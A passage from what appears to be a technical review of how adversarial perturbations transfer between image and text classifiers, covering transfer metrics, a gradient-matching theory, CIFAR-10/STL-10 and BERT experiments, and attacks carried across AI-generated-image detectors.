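If the transferred perturbation changes the output of f₂ by 0.2 and the worst perturbation for f₂ changes it by 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. A value of 1 means the transferred attack does as much damage as a white-box attack. The ratio is better than a fooling rate for comparing targets because it accounts for how fragile each target is.

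The second quantity, α₂, concerns direction. Let u₁(x) and u₂(x) be the changes that δ₁ causes in the outputs of f₁ and f₂, each scaled to length 1. Then

α₂ = ‖ average over x of u₁(x) u₂(x)ᵀ ‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the outputs of f₂ always move in a way that corresponds to the movement of f₁, the matrices being averaged reinforce one another. If the correspondence changes from image to image, they cancel.

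A one-dimensional example from the paper shows why α₁ isn't enough. In it, f₁(x) = x², while f₂(x) is x² for positive x and −x² for negative x, with inputs between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5, increasing x is the most damaging change for both functions, and both outputs rise. At x = −0.5, decreasing x is the most damaging change for both, but f₁ rises while f₂ falls. The attack always transfers perfectly, so α₁ = 1. But u₁u₂ is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, so α₂ = 0, and no layer g can turn one function into the other.

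α₂ is harder to interpret in higher dimensions. Two identical models whose outputs move equally often in each of ten directions would score only 1/√10, or about 0.32, so a low value can result from varied attacks rather than poor correspondence.

### From matching gradients to matching functions

The proof has three steps. The first connects attacks with gradients. For perturbations built on the target model f_T and applied to f_S, Liang and colleagues show that

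min over g of ‖∇f_T − ∇(g∘f_S)‖ = √(1 − R) · ‖∇f_T‖.

The left side is the part of the target's gradient that no added layer can reproduce from the source model. R lies between 0 and 1 and combines versions of α₁ and α₂ extended to cover weaker perturbation directions as well as the worst one. Half of the gradient remains unmatched when R = 0.75, and none when R = 1.

The next step goes from matching gradients to matching functions. If two functions have nearly the same slope everywhere, they differ by little more than a constant, which g can supply. The theorem allows the data distribution to shift somewhat between the two sides and adds a term that grows with the curvature of the functions and the spread of the data. This term may be large for sharply curved networks, and then matching gradients guarantee little. The last step compares the source model with the true labels instead of f_T,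 which adds at most the error of f_T.

The theorems assume perturbations small enough that the networks behave linearly, which is doubtful at ε = 10 or 16. They also assume smooth functions, a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and fine-tuning of only one linear layer, but developers of the fine-grained classifiers usually retrain every layer.

The theory's conclusions also depend on the direction of transfer. Its cleanest result is for perturbations built on the target model and applied to the source model, the reverse of what an attacker does. From source to target, the conclusion depends on which model has more outputs. When the source has more, as with a 1,000-class surrogate and a ten-digit target, successful attacks imply that the surrogate's features are useful for the target task, but the converse doesn't hold. An ImageNet network may well have all the features needed to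 read digits, but most of its outputs have nothing to do with digits, and a perturbation that changes those outputs may not change the digit model's prediction. The weak transfer from ImageNet to house numbers is therefore compatible with the theory.

### How far the experiments support it

Liang and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each adapted to STL-10. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 adapted best, with accuracies of 77% and 78%. They also had the highest values of α₁, 0.54 and 0.61, for perturbations made using a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10. Much of their lead in α₁ may be due to the design they share with that model. Among the other three networks, accuracy ranged from 28% to 55%, while α₁ stayed between 0.32 and 0.35.

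Another experiment bears directly on shared classes. The team trained five ResNet-18 surrogates on parts of CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of animals and vehicles, then attacked a ResNet-18 trained only on the vehicles in STL-10. In the table, similarity is how closely the surrogate's mixture matched the target's.

| Similarity | Accuracy after adapting to the target task | α₁ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
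| 0% | 45.00% | 0.310 | 0.146 |
| 25% | 45.68% | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| 50% | 59.09% | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| 75% | 71.62% | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| 100% | 81.84% | 0.358 | 0.357 |

The usefulness of the features nearly doubled, but α₁ barely changed. A surrogate with no relevant classes did 87% as much damage as one with all of them. The correlation between α₁ and the loss after adaptation was only −0.06, whereas a strong link would have given a value near −1. The paper nevertheless presents the experiment as evidence that surrogates with more useful features make stronger attacks.

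The direction measure, α₂, more than doubled, and about three quarters of the increase came in the first step, from 0% to 25% similarity. This fits the results for targeted attacks, where a related class was often needed to steer a model to a chosen answer but not to cause errors. Both datasets consist of small everyday photographs and every network was a ResNet-18, so the surrogate and target still had much in common when their classes did not overlap.

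In the paper's text experiments, by contrast, the domain made a large difference. The target model classified IMDB film reviews, and all models started from the language model BERT. Attacks from two surrogates trained on other reviews reached α₁ values of 0.58 and 0.65, compared with 0.29 for a surrogate trained on news topics and 0.15 for one trained to detect fake news. Shared pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee transfer when the later tasks are very different. These results are only a hint of what would happen with images, because they come from four surrogates and the attacks change words instead of pixel values.

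### Detectors trained on different image sources

Detectors of AI-generated images let researchers keep the classes fixed ("real" and "synthetic") while changing the generator that produced the synthetic training images, the detection method, or both.

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) found very broad transfer between three methods that reconstruct an image with a generative model and assess it by the reconstruction error. They trained each method on the output of four generators. At ε = 8, perturbations built on one method lowered the average accuracy of the others to between 49% and 52%, across all combinations of training sources.

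The paper describes this as a collapse to near-random guessing. However, half of the images were real and half synthetic, so a detector that gives every image the same label also scores 50%. For one of the three methods, the average was exactly 50.00% with no variation between training sources, which suggests that the detector did give every image the same label. If so, the transferred attack fooled it on only one of the two kinds of image, whereas a white-box attack fooled it on nearly all of both.

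Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, tested four detectors that work in more varied ways, with images from five generators. They trained their attack network on one detector and one generator's images. The attack usually still worked on other generators' images against the same detector, but it often failed against a different detector. Before any attack, the four detectors caught about 90% of synthetic images on average. For one pair of detectors, the target caught only 6% of the altered synthetic images when the attack was transferred in one direction and 96% in the other.

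In both studies, the source of the training images mattered less than what the detectors respond to. Jiang and colleagues tested methods that all depend on reconstruction error, and all their detectors learned from real ImageNet photographs, so a perturbation that disturbs the error for one is likely to disturb it for the rest. Awad and colleagues tested detectors that share no such signal. Their lopsided pair also counts against predicting transfer from the distance between two datasets, because that distance is the same in both directions.
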